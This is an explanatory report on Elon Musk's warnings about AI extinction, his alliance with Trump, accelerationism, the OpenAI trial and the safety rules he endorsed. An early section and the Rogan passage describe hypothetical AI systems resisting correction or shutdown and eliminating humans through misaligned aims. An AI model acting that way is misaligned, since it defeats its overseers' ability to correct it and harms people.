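# Elon Musk between AI extinction warnings and Trump-era deregulation

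## Who Musk is in AI and what is in dispute

Elon Musk is an American businessman who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He co-founded OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Since at least 2014 he has warned that artificial intelligence could end human civilisation, and has asked governments to regulate it. He was the largest donor to Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign and worked for several months in Trump's administration, which cut back federal oversight of AI.

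Observers disagree about how these facts fit together. Shortly after Trump's election, Axios, in *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024), described Musk as having "two very different personas" on AI rules. In one, he had helped found OpenAI as protection against runaway machines and had just backed a California safety bill. In the other, he was campaigning against "woke" AI and had built xAI around dropping guardrails on hate speech and misinformation. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI, was counting on Musk to press Trump for strict rules. Trump supporters who considered such rules a burden were also counting on his support.

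### A dated outline

- 2015: Musk co-founds OpenAI as a nonprofit and supplies its first money.
- 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI.
- March 2023: Musk signs an open letter asking AI developers to pause.
- March 2023: Musk founds xAI, which he announces in July.
- July 2024: Musk endorses Trump for president.
- August 2024: Musk backs SB 1047, a California bill that would have put new duties on developers of advanced AI. The governor later vetoes it.
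- January to May 2025: Musk leads, in effect, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that Trump set up to cut federal spending and staff.
- June 2025: Musk and Trump fall out in public over a spending bill. They later reconcile.
- February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- October 2026: Musk is again the biggest known donor in a national election, as Colvin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests*. His giving for the cycle soon passes $445 million, by the count of Allison and Hull in *Musk's donations top $445 million in push for Republicans in US midterms*.

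SpaceX renamed its AI unit, originally called xAI, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. For simplicity, this report calls it xAI throughout.

Musk founded an AI company in the same month he asked AI companies to pause, well over a year before he endorsed Trump. He backed the California bill a month after the endorsement. This sequence is evidence against the simplest account, in which Musk feared AI, then joined the right and stopped asking for rules.

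### The extinction worry

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The concern arises because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and can only partly check what aims the systems have learned. A system with slightly wrong aims does limited harm while it is weaker than its supervisors. If it became far more capable than they are, it would have a reason to stop them from correcting it or switching it off, since correction would interfere with its aims, and they might be unable to prevent this. This could happen without anyone building a malicious machine. Some sceptics doubt that AI will become so much more capable than the people controlling it, and others expect bad aims to show while people can still fix them.

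In 2017, Musk told US state governors that AI is a risk to civilisation as a whole, whereas car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs harm some individuals. On the day Musk announced xAI, Pastis (2023) recalled the speech in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon,’*.

The word "safety" has more than one meaning in this debate. For people with Musk's worry, it means keeping very powerful systems under control. For a company with a chatbot on the market, it also means stopping the chatbot from producing antisemitic text or fake pornography. In 2024 Musk seems to have wanted roughly strict controls of the first sort and none of the second. In practice the two are hard to separate. Axios gave the example of tests that the US Department of Energy was running with the AI company Anthropic to make sure that Anthropic's models would not help a user build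 a nuclear weapon. Musk warns about catastrophes of this kind, but a company would most likely try to prevent one by restricting what its model will say, and Musk and others on the right denounce such restrictions as censorship.

The other term is "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in a 2014 book for a hypothetical machine that would surpass human ability. He treated the dangers as scenarios rather than forecasts. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so in an official American document the phrase may now refer to an ordinary chatbot. Musk adopted the new usage within days and posted the cover of Bostrom's book alongside it, International Business Times Australia reported in *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename a Company*.

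### Accelerationism and e/acc

Accelerationism is the view that developers should build AI as fast as possible, and that attempts to slow or restrict them do more harm than good. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the online movement that gave this view its name and slogans. Its name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about extinction from AI. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, introduced e/acc in May 2022 under the Twitter pseudonym Beff Jezos, in a post that The New Atlantis quoted in *Tech Strikes Back*.

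*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement by the movement's founders, begins with thermodynamics. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture more of that energy, and the founders see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process. They then borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. They argue that governments should leave new technology to the market, because regulation suppresses variation and regulators work from crude models of a system too complex to predict. They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", because intelligence will have to move into machines if it is to spread to the stars.

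The argument is weakest where it moves from physics to policy. Fisher's theorem concerns heritable fitness in a population of organisms, and it extends to companies and laws only by analogy. Even if the analogy holds, a process that favours whatever captures the most energy might not favour human beings. A reader commenting on the post made a related objection, describing a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the patient's nutrients will be useful to the ecosystem. The replacement of people by machines is the catastrophe Musk says he fears, but for at least some of e/acc's founders it seems closer to the goal.

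Most accelerationists in politics use none of this. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a more marketable version of the position, a manifesto that blamed regulation for stifling human ingenuity. David Sacks, an investor and podcast host whom Trump appointed as his AI "czar", helped to build the administration's programme on a still simpler premise, which *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China as the main threat. A person can accept that premise without any view about the fate of biological life. Even someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility can accept it, if they think losing to China is worse.

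Musk's own language is not always consistent, and some of it resembles Verdon's. In autumn 2026 he wrote that spreading super intelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", a remark quoted by Cybernews in *“Super intelligence” fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI* (2026). In this metaphor, humanity is the bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

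### The tech right and the populist right

The tech right is the group of technology founders and investors who joined Trump's coalition around 2024, among them Sacks and Andreessen. The populist right is the part of that coalition that distrusts large technology companies and often favours rules on AI. Its best-known figures are Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist who hosts the podcast "War Room", and Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri. Both groups helped return Trump to office, but the R Street Institute described them as "not a natural alliance" in *Can Trump Hold the Tech Right and Populist Right Together?*.

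Extinction is one of the populists' worries about AI, but usually not the main one. *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI*, published in Mint, sorts their objections into practical and spiritual ones. The practical fears are mass unemployment among working-class Americans and manipulative chatbots in the hands of children. The spiritual objections include Bannon's prediction of a "techno-feudalism" that turns citizens into digital serfs, and Hawley's attack on the idea that people should use AI to enhance their bodies and minds. So Musk's warnings do not by themselves make him an ally of Bannon. The tech right and the populists disagree most directly over preemption, the use of federal power to block or override state AI laws, which the tech right wants even though many populists want to keep those laws.

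Most Republican politicians belong to neither of these two groups. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, describes three camps. The "techno-optimists" are the smallest, and the "skeptics" come mainly from the religious and populist right. The third camp is a large, persuadable middle that includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans. These politicians generally favour business and oppose regulation, but they have no strong convictions about AI. They usually side with the techno-optimists and make minor concessions, such as asking data centres to pay extra for their power.

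The labels are imprecise. The magazine took its comparison of unchecked AI development to a runaway train from an adviser to Alliance for a Better Future, which it described as a socially conservative policy group. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that divides American AI politics into six groups, lists an organisation of the same name as an ally of the tech right. Views on chip exports don't follow the labels either. Sacks supports selling advanced American chips to Chinese customers, while conservative think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI oppose it.

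Writers have also found it hard to say where Musk stands. New Lines Magazine, in *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*, described him as the leader of the "techno-oligarchs" against Bannon's populists. In April 2025, UnHerd ran an article on accelerationists' power over White House AI policy and asked in the caption to his photograph whether he was "a moderating influence".

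### The capture claim and how to test it

The wider dispute is over whether accelerationism captured the American right. The claim is that a small group of founders and investors used donations, appointments and access to Trump to take control of the right's AI policy, even though many voters on the right distrust the companies that benefit from that policy.

People with little else in common have made versions of this claim. Platformer's *The e/accs inch closer to the White House* was an early one, from the time when Trump chose his running mate in 2024. A year later Fortune (2025) described the event for Trump's AI Action Plan as "a victory lap" for accelerationists. Tech Policy Press, in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, made the case as a critic of the technology industry, and Ehrett (2026), in *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, made it on behalf of social conservatives who felt cheated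 by their partners. 404 Media took the opposite line in a headline: *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*. ("Decel" is e/acc slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.)

Some of this disagreement arises because people don't define "capture". It means that a faction controls a coalition's decisions on a subject, even when the coalition's voters or other leaders disagree. Four questions test for it.

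- Who holds the posts? Appointments give people access and the chance to draft policy. They are an imperfect measure of control, since an official can lose every argument, and an adviser such as Sacks can keep his influence after giving up the title.
- What reasons do official texts give? An order that appeals to speed, regulatory burdens and the race with China rests on accelerationist grounds. One that appeals to jobs or children does not.
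- Who wins when the coalition splits? This carries the most weight, because control shows only where somebody wanted a different outcome.
- Do legislators and voters agree? If they do, accelerationists have persuaded the right, which is a different thing from capturing it. If they do not, and policy still goes the accelerationists' way, then the capture reaches the White House but perhaps not the party.

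A policy can also please accelerationists even if they did not cause it. Republicans favoured light regulation long before e/acc emerged, and the large middle camp might have voted for much of the same programme without accelerationist pressure. Accelerationists' influence is easier to judge in cases where they wanted something that ordinary pro-business Republicans did not, or wanted it much more.

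Musk is a useful case for testing the claim because he had money, access, and a professed fear of AI that accelerationists dismiss. If AI policy moved away from caution while he was close to the president, he may have argued for caution and lost, kept quiet, or helped bring about the shift. Each possibility would imply something different about who controls the coalition.

### Why the kind of evidence matters

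Musk's stated opinions are not enough to tell those possibilities apart, because they take little effort to give and he gives many of them to different audiences. An interview shows what he wants listeners to think he believes, which may not be what he believes. Testimony under oath deserves somewhat more trust, because he can be penalized for a false answer. When he signs a letter or publicly endorses a bill, he commits himself to specific demands that others can later hold against him, though doing so requires little of him at the time.

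Musk's political donations are evidence of what he wants, because they cost him money and federal law puts much of it on the public record. But one donation can serve many purposes. Federal agencies regulate most of Musk's businesses, and Allison and Hull point out that his planned merger of SpaceX and Tesla will face regulators too, and that a Democratic House could investigate DOGE. Musk therefore has ample reason to fund Republican victories even if he never thinks about AI. The hundreds of millions of dollars he gave show how much he wanted the party to win, but very little about which AI policy he wanted from it.

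Musk's government service likewise proves that he had the opportunity to influence AI policy, but not that he used it. A lawsuit is better evidence of what a company opposes, because the company must state its objections in a complaint under its own name and pay lawyers to defend them. However, lawyers choose the arguments most likely to win, which may not be the company's reasons for suing.

Reports of private telephone calls are only as reliable as the people who described them. Those people are often anonymous, and both Musk's rivals and his allies may have reasons to exaggerate his role. Two articles that rely on the same unnamed official count as one source.

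xAI's conduct under Musk is harder to explain away, because he can impose precautions there without waiting for Congress or the president, although competition limits him as it does every other developer. His motives come last because nobody can observe them directly. Axios suggested in 2024 that his stance on regulation might become "less a matter of philosophy than of self-interest" once he owned a company in the AI race. But he might also have founded xAI because he sincerely feared AI and trusted nobody else to build it.

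## What he has said about extinction: interviews, posts and sworn testimony

### The demon and the "speciesist"

Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October 2014, while answering an audience question at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference for the centenary of its aeronautics and astronautics department. Part of the question was whether he planned to enter the field of AI himself. He ignored that part, according to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*. He said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was "increasingly inclined" to favour national and perhaps international oversight. He then compared AI developers to the man in old stories who draws a pentagram, brings holy water and feels sure he can control the demon he has summoned, which Musk said "doesn't work out".

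He had been saying similar things all year. In August he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". But he was also funding AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* noted that he, the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had invested $40 million in Vicarious, which hoped to build an artificial brain able to think like a person. Musk told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on what was happening. So he was already both warning about AI and funding it before OpenAI, xAI or his alliance with Trump. These early warnings are among his more credible ones, since he had no AI product to sell and little obvious reason to exaggerate.

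Musk's quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, also dates from before OpenAI. By Musk's account, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species, because Musk cared more about the survival of humans than about future machines. Musk brought up the quarrel again in April 2026, when he testified to a jury about how OpenAI began (Roytburg, 2026). The view he attributes to Page is close to what e/acc's founders later wrote about having no allegiance to biology. If the story is accurate, Musk rejected the most radical accelerationist idea years before the movement had a name. But it is his own account of a private argument, in which he appears as humanity's defender.

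In September 2018, some months after leaving OpenAI, Musk raised the same worry on Joe Rogan's podcast. In notes published with the transcript, Singju Post summarises Musk's fear that unregulated AI could become more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### What the percentages refer to

Musk began to talk about probabilities after he founded xAI. In November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit, he said AI would most likely be a force for good, "but the probability of it going bad is not 0%". Taylor (2023) also quoted him as saying that developers would find regulation "annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing".

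Musk gave the range of 10 to 20 percent in an interview for the Future Investment Initiative, a Saudi investment summit in Riyadh, about a week before the 2024 US election. He said AI was "most likely going to be great", but there was a chance "that could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) notes that xAI was reportedly in talks at the time to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

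Musk was estimating the chance of AI "going bad", and he did not say how bad. He called AI "a significant existential threat" in the same interview, so he was presumably thinking of extinction among other things. But anyone who cites this interview for a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction is adding something he didn't say. The difference matters because a 10 percent chance that all of the roughly eight billion people alive die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which is far worse than the ordinary business risk that a technology disappoints.

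Musk came closer to an extinction estimate four months later, again on Rogan's podcast. Sportskeeda quotes him as putting the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and adding, "Only 20% chance of annihilation". Muskwiki, a reference site about Musk, dates the episode to 28 February 2025. He was then running DOGE and saying little in public about AI policy.

Musk's 20 percent chance of "annihilation" probably covers everything he would count as very bad, with annihilation as the most vivid example. His two figures add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a future that is bad but survivable. Yet he went straight on to describe one, in which an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" oppresses people and executes those who misgender someone. That would be "a miserable outcome", but some people would survive it. It's hard to be sure what he meant, because he was talking off the cuff and Rogan had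 asked whether AI might help with technical problems such as heat shields.

In July 2025, after leaving the government, Musk launched a new version of Grok and said he still thought AI would "most likely" turn out well. He added that he would want to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly (Fortune, 2025). That is a strange remark from someone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe, and it sounds more like resignation than a warning.

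### How the danger changed

Musk's explanation of what would go wrong has changed more than his estimate of the odds. In 2014 he worried that people would build something powerful and be unable to control it. By 2023 he was more worried about the politics of the people training AI. On the eve of the British summit, he told Rogan that developers could teach an AI the values that he thought had ruined downtown San Francisco. If so, he said, someone could also teach an AI that it ought to make humanity extinct. According to the Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence*, he was thinking of Les Knight, founder of a movement for voluntary human extinction.

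He gave Rogan a longer version in October 2025, according to a rough machine transcript, Speak's *#2404*. He said that nobody would ultimately control a digital superintelligence, any more than a chimpanzee controls humans, but people could still choose the values they gave it. Developers first train a model on text from the internet, much of which Musk considers infected by a "woke mind virus". Human tutors then mark the model's answers as good or bad, which adjusts its behaviour. If the tutors reward it for saying false things, or for putting one concern above everything else, it may keep that habit as it grows more powerful. A model that had learned that nothing is worse than misgendering might conclude that the safest course was to eliminate all humans, because then nobody could misgender anyone.

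The example is a political joke, but safety researchers take seriously the worry behind it, that a powerful system could have slightly wrong aims. Musk said the most important thing for safety was that an AI be "maximally truth seeking". This remedy is less convincing, because accurate information doesn't determine a system's goals. Even an AI with complete information about human beings might not have the goal of keeping them alive.

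Musk's remedy for the risk of extinction, making sure that the winning AI has the right values, is also convenient for him, because he presents his own company as the one trying to supply them. In the same conversation he said that xAI had made an immense effort to get Grok to say what is true, and he cited a comparison in which, he claimed, only Grok weighed human lives equally. In 2014 the same fear had led him to suggest government oversight. He was already emphasizing AI's values in 2023, after he founded xAI but before he endorsed Trump, so the alliance with Trump can't have started the shift.

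### Musk v. OpenAI

In the spring of 2026 Musk repeated his warnings under oath, in a lawsuit he had filed in 2024 against OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's deputy, Greg Brockman. He said they had taken the $38 million he gave OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit and built a for-profit company without his knowledge. He sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and also sued Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm.

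OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers argued that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of OpenAI and wanted to help xAI catch up, according to AP's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI* (2026).

Musk was the first witness. He testified for more than seven hours over three days, according to Reuters' *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). On the first day, 28 April, he told the nine jurors that AI "could kill us all". He contrasted a future like *Star Trek* with one like the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. The second gave the Washington Examiner its headline, *Musk warns against ‘Terminator outcome’ in OpenAI testimony* (2026). In testimony quoted in TechRadar's *‘The worst-case situation is where it is a Terminator situation’*, he also said that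 "the biggest risk would be that AI kills us all" and that people must develop these systems with extreme care to avoid it.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, according to AP's *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk* (2026). "They got it. It's enough," she said of the jury, SFist (2026) reported.

The oath adds limited weight to these statements. A court can punish a witness for lying about what Page said to him or what Altman promised, but hardly for saying that AI might kill everyone, which is an opinion about the future that many researchers share. Musk also had a reason to stress the danger in that courtroom. If OpenAI's purpose was to protect humanity, abandoning it for profit looks much worse than an ordinary dispute between founders. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*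 (2026) contrasted this self-portrait with OpenAI's argument that he had been comfortable with a for-profit company so long as he expected to control it, though the two could both be true.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The finding was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Jurors answered only the timing questions on their form and never reached the allegations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). No jury has therefore decided whether Musk was telling the truth about OpenAI's founding or about his motives for suing. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

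### Autumn 2026

Musk's statements from the following autumn are short, and they seem to point in different directions.

- 12 September: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower progress in AI. Musk posted "Dario is right".
- 24 September: Musk said, "We will keep accelerating."
- 29 September: At the White House, where technology companies were signing a voluntary accord with Trump, Musk forecast an "age of abundance".
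- 5 November: Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause on advanced AI. Musk replied, "It's a Brave New World".

Amodei had proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to any of these proposals.

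By then Musk and Amodei were also doing business together. SpaceX had disclosed in May that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month to use the data centres it had built to train Grok, according to The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. The article adds that the deal had fuelled doubts about whether xAI was still competitive, and that more than 50 of its researchers and engineers had left since February. Musk's endorsement of slower progress is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would usually be from someone whose company is racing to build AI. He was agreeing with a very large customer, and a slowdown at the frontier does the least harm to a company that is behind. Neither point shows that he was insincere, and a slowdown might also have reduced what Anthropic wanted to spend on his data centres.

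Musk said "We will keep accelerating" only twelve days later. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks AI companies should slow down only if they all do. Many people in the industry hold that view, and it's a reasonable one, because a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to a rival. But he didn't state that condition in either remark. The second remark also fits what he had told SpaceX's staff that summer, that the company had to win on AI, which could make up about 99 percent of its value within four or five years. Advanced Television's *SpaceX's 'Town Hall' staff meeting with Musk* (2026) gives details of the meeting.

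The forecast of abundance doesn't contradict his earlier estimates either. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well, a wonderful future is the likely outcome. But he mentions different parts of the forecast at different times. He told the jury mostly about the chance that AI kills everyone, and told Trump's guests about abundance. At the 2026 All-In Summit, the conference of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Musk answered a question about fears of AI by joking that we are all going to die anyway, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.

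The reply to Ansari is the hardest to interpret. In her post, she asked for "a pause on advanced AI development", regulation of the industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Musk had signed a call for a pause three and a half years earlier, but he neither agreed with her nor argued. *Brave New World* is Aldous Huxley's novel about a comfortable dictatorship, and Musk's reply might have meant that AI was leading there, that Ansari's controls would lead there, or just that times had changed. The context suggests he was not pleased. Two days before, Democrats had made major gains in Congress after he had spent heavily on their opponents. Rediff's *Brave new world* sets the reply beside another of his posts from that week: "Data centres in space looking pretty appealing right now."

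In October he was still warning about AI, telling the writer Walter Isaacson that it was a potential existential threat and that he had joined in building it because he couldn't stop it alone. At the start of December he told Tablet, an American magazine, that AI was one of three things that might end civilisation, alongside a natural catastrophe and a world war. *Маск заявил о риске гибели цивилизации из-за нейросетей*, an article in the Russian newspaper AiF, reports both conversations. In the Tablet interview, Musk proposed keeping copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Such copies would be useful after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, but much less so against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably leave Earth too.

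Other parts of the Tablet interview were closer to the argument he had made to Rogan. He said that somebody would inevitably worship AI, because a superintelligence would seem "somewhat godlike". He suggested that humans might be a safeguard against one that turned hostile, and he wanted developers to give AI American values such as freedom of thought, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026).

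### Whether his estimate moved

Musk's estimate of the risk did not fall as xAI grew and he moved closer to Trump, as one would expect if he had adjusted it to suit his interests. He went from "not 0%" in 2023, to 10 to 20 percent during the 2024 campaign, to 20 percent while he was working in Trump's government, when he also used his strongest word, "annihilation". The increase is probably noise, since he used different words each time and is generally loose with forecasts. In the Riyadh interview he also predicted that AI would be able to do anything a human can within a year or two, and he has called himself "pathologically optimistic".

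His view of what to do about the risk changed. In 2014 he thought governments should probably oversee AI, and in 2023 he still wanted a referee. By late 2025 he was telling Rogan that the most important thing was for AI to seek the truth, which a company can attempt without any new law. This is roughly what one would expect if he still feared AI but his interests had changed, or if he had looked at how governments handle technology and lost faith in them.

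Musk was already warning about AI in 2014, nine years before Grok existed, so salesmanship is a poor explanation for his fear. It could better explain what he has said since 2023, because a warning that AI might destroy humanity also advertises AI as immensely powerful, which helps a founder raising billions of dollars. A more plausible doubt is how much the belief influences him now. People can sincerely hold a belief and still set it aside when it conflicts with their interests, and no one can tell from his interviews whether he does this.

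Musk has told a jury that AI could kill everyone, so he cannot later say that the possibility never occurred to him. His statements are weaker evidence of what he believes.

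## Which safety rules he has put his name to

Since 2023, Musk or his company xAI has publicly backed at least five texts meant to make AI safer: an open letter, a California bill, two sets of voluntary promises by AI companies, and part of a European code. If everyone had complied, some of these would have burdened xAI much more than others. That burden is a better guide to his commitment than the strength of the wording, because it's easy to support rules that restrict only one's competitors.

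### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, published its open letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies could have kept selling and refining their existing systems. The signatories wanted a "verifiable" pause, but Fortune (2023) noted that they didn't explain how to verify it. They wrote that governments "should step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs refused. They also asked for independent audits before training and for governments to track large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

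Musk already had a competing company by then. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a Nevada business filing lists him as director of X.AI Corporation, founded on 9 March. That was 20 days before the letter made headlines, which rules out the explanation that he set up the company because he saw that nobody would pause. That explanation would fit the order of events in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, a live account of the OpenAI trial, which says Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI.

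The obvious charge is that Musk wanted time to catch up. A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI but not xAI, which had no model yet. A six-month pause starting at the end of March would have ended in late September. xAI released its first version of Grok that November and said it was weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would not have delayed it.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, raised a version of this charge at the 2026 trial, asking Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. Savitt also questioned whether Musk was "the paladin of safety and regulation" and, according to Axios, implied that he worried more about safety when someone else controlled the technology. Savitt had an interest in making Musk look bad, but the dates support the charge.

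There are decent reasons to doubt that Musk signed the letter to give himself time to catch up. He had been warning about AI for nine years, and thousands of people with no AI company signed it too. He also doesn't seem to have expected a pause. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that he told a technology conference in France in June 2023 that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree" to one but wanted to be on record as favouring it. If so, he could hardly have been relying on a pause to catch up. But he said this after the letter had failed, so he may have understated his earlier hopes.

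His reply also makes the signature less impressive, because he was asking for something he thought nobody would do and that would not have slowed his own company if they had. To the extent that he really expected nothing to come of the letter, the accusation of a deliberate scheme looks weak, but he seems to have given up nothing by signing.

No major lab paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Bill Gates declined to sign because he doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long predicted that advanced AI will kill everyone, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite pause.

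Musk and the other signatories of the letter wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This is hard to reconcile with his later view that the best protection is for the right company to train AI to seek the truth.

### SB 1047

Musk's support for SB 1047 is much stronger evidence. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophes from very advanced models. It would have applied to any model that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. It would also have covered a new version of such a model if a developer spent more than $10 million adapting it.

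Developers of these models would have had several duties.

- Before training, they would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure they could shut the model down.
- Before release, they would have had to assess the risks, take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, and send the state a statement of compliance.
- From 2026, they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year.
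- They would also have had to report safety incidents, and could not have punished employees who reported problems.

The "critical harms" included the creation or use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and crimes on that scale that a model committed largely by itself. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

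On 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly voted on SB 1047, Musk posted that California should probably pass the AI safety bill, though it was a "tough call" and would upset some people. He compared AI to other products that governments regulate because they might endanger the public. He also said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. His well-known public warnings go back about half that long.

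Support for the bill did not follow party lines. Supporters included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, the Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, two OpenAI whistleblowers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 Hollywood celebrities. Opponents included OpenAI, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, also campaigned against the bill, three months after investing in xAI. Andreessen and Musk had both endorsed Trump in July, so within weeks of joining the tech right, Musk publicly opposed one of its leaders, who was also one of his investors, on the country's most important AI safety bill.

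Critics thought the bill was vaguely worded and would help the largest companies at the expense of smaller ones. They argued that a developer could not be confident in advance that nobody would use its model to cause a catastrophe. Supporters replied that "reasonable care" did not require certainty and that existing law already held developers to that standard. They also pointed out that the bill would not cover a company spending less than $100 million on a model unless it adapted somebody else's very large one. Musk endorsed the version that Wiener had weakened on 15 August by dropping a proposed new regulator and the threat of perjury charges.

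The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the state Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day. Given these margins, Musk's post probably made little difference to the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models for their size rather than for how people used them, which he said could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

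This is the strongest example because the bill would have bound Musk's own company, xAI. It covered every developer doing business in California, so moving xAI to Texas would not have exempted it. Musk was building a data centre in Memphis that summer with 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so he must have expected to pass the bill's thresholds soon. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, almost certainly passed both thresholds. He was therefore asking the state to make xAI pay for audits and risk large fines.

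There are reasons to discount his support somewhat. He had filed his federal lawsuit against OpenAI earlier that month, and may have enjoyed backing a bill that OpenAI opposed. An audit costs little compared with training a frontier model. He is also not known to have campaigned or spent money for the bill beyond writing a post. But a grudge against OpenAI seems a poor reason to accept the same burden for xAI, especially when he could have stayed silent and avoided annoying his investors and new political allies. More likely, in August 2024 he still thought governments should regulate the most dangerous models and was willing to have his own regulated.

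### The promises xAI made in Seoul and Brussels

xAI had already made a promise of its own by the time of that post. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below a set limit. On paper this is a conditional pause, and more relevant to extinction than most of what governments have since required. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has crossed them, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks the promise.

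The European Commission published the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. The code is tied to the EU's AI Act, which places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it has an accepted way of showing that it meets those duties. Companies that decline must prove compliance another way and lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice* (2025).

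The code has three chapters.

| Chapter | Whom it concerns | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All providers of general-purpose models, who must document how their models work | Refused |
| Copyright | All providers, who must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Refused |
| Safety and Security | Only the few providers of the most advanced models | Signed |

The third chapter covers the dangers Musk talks about. Companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce risks such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

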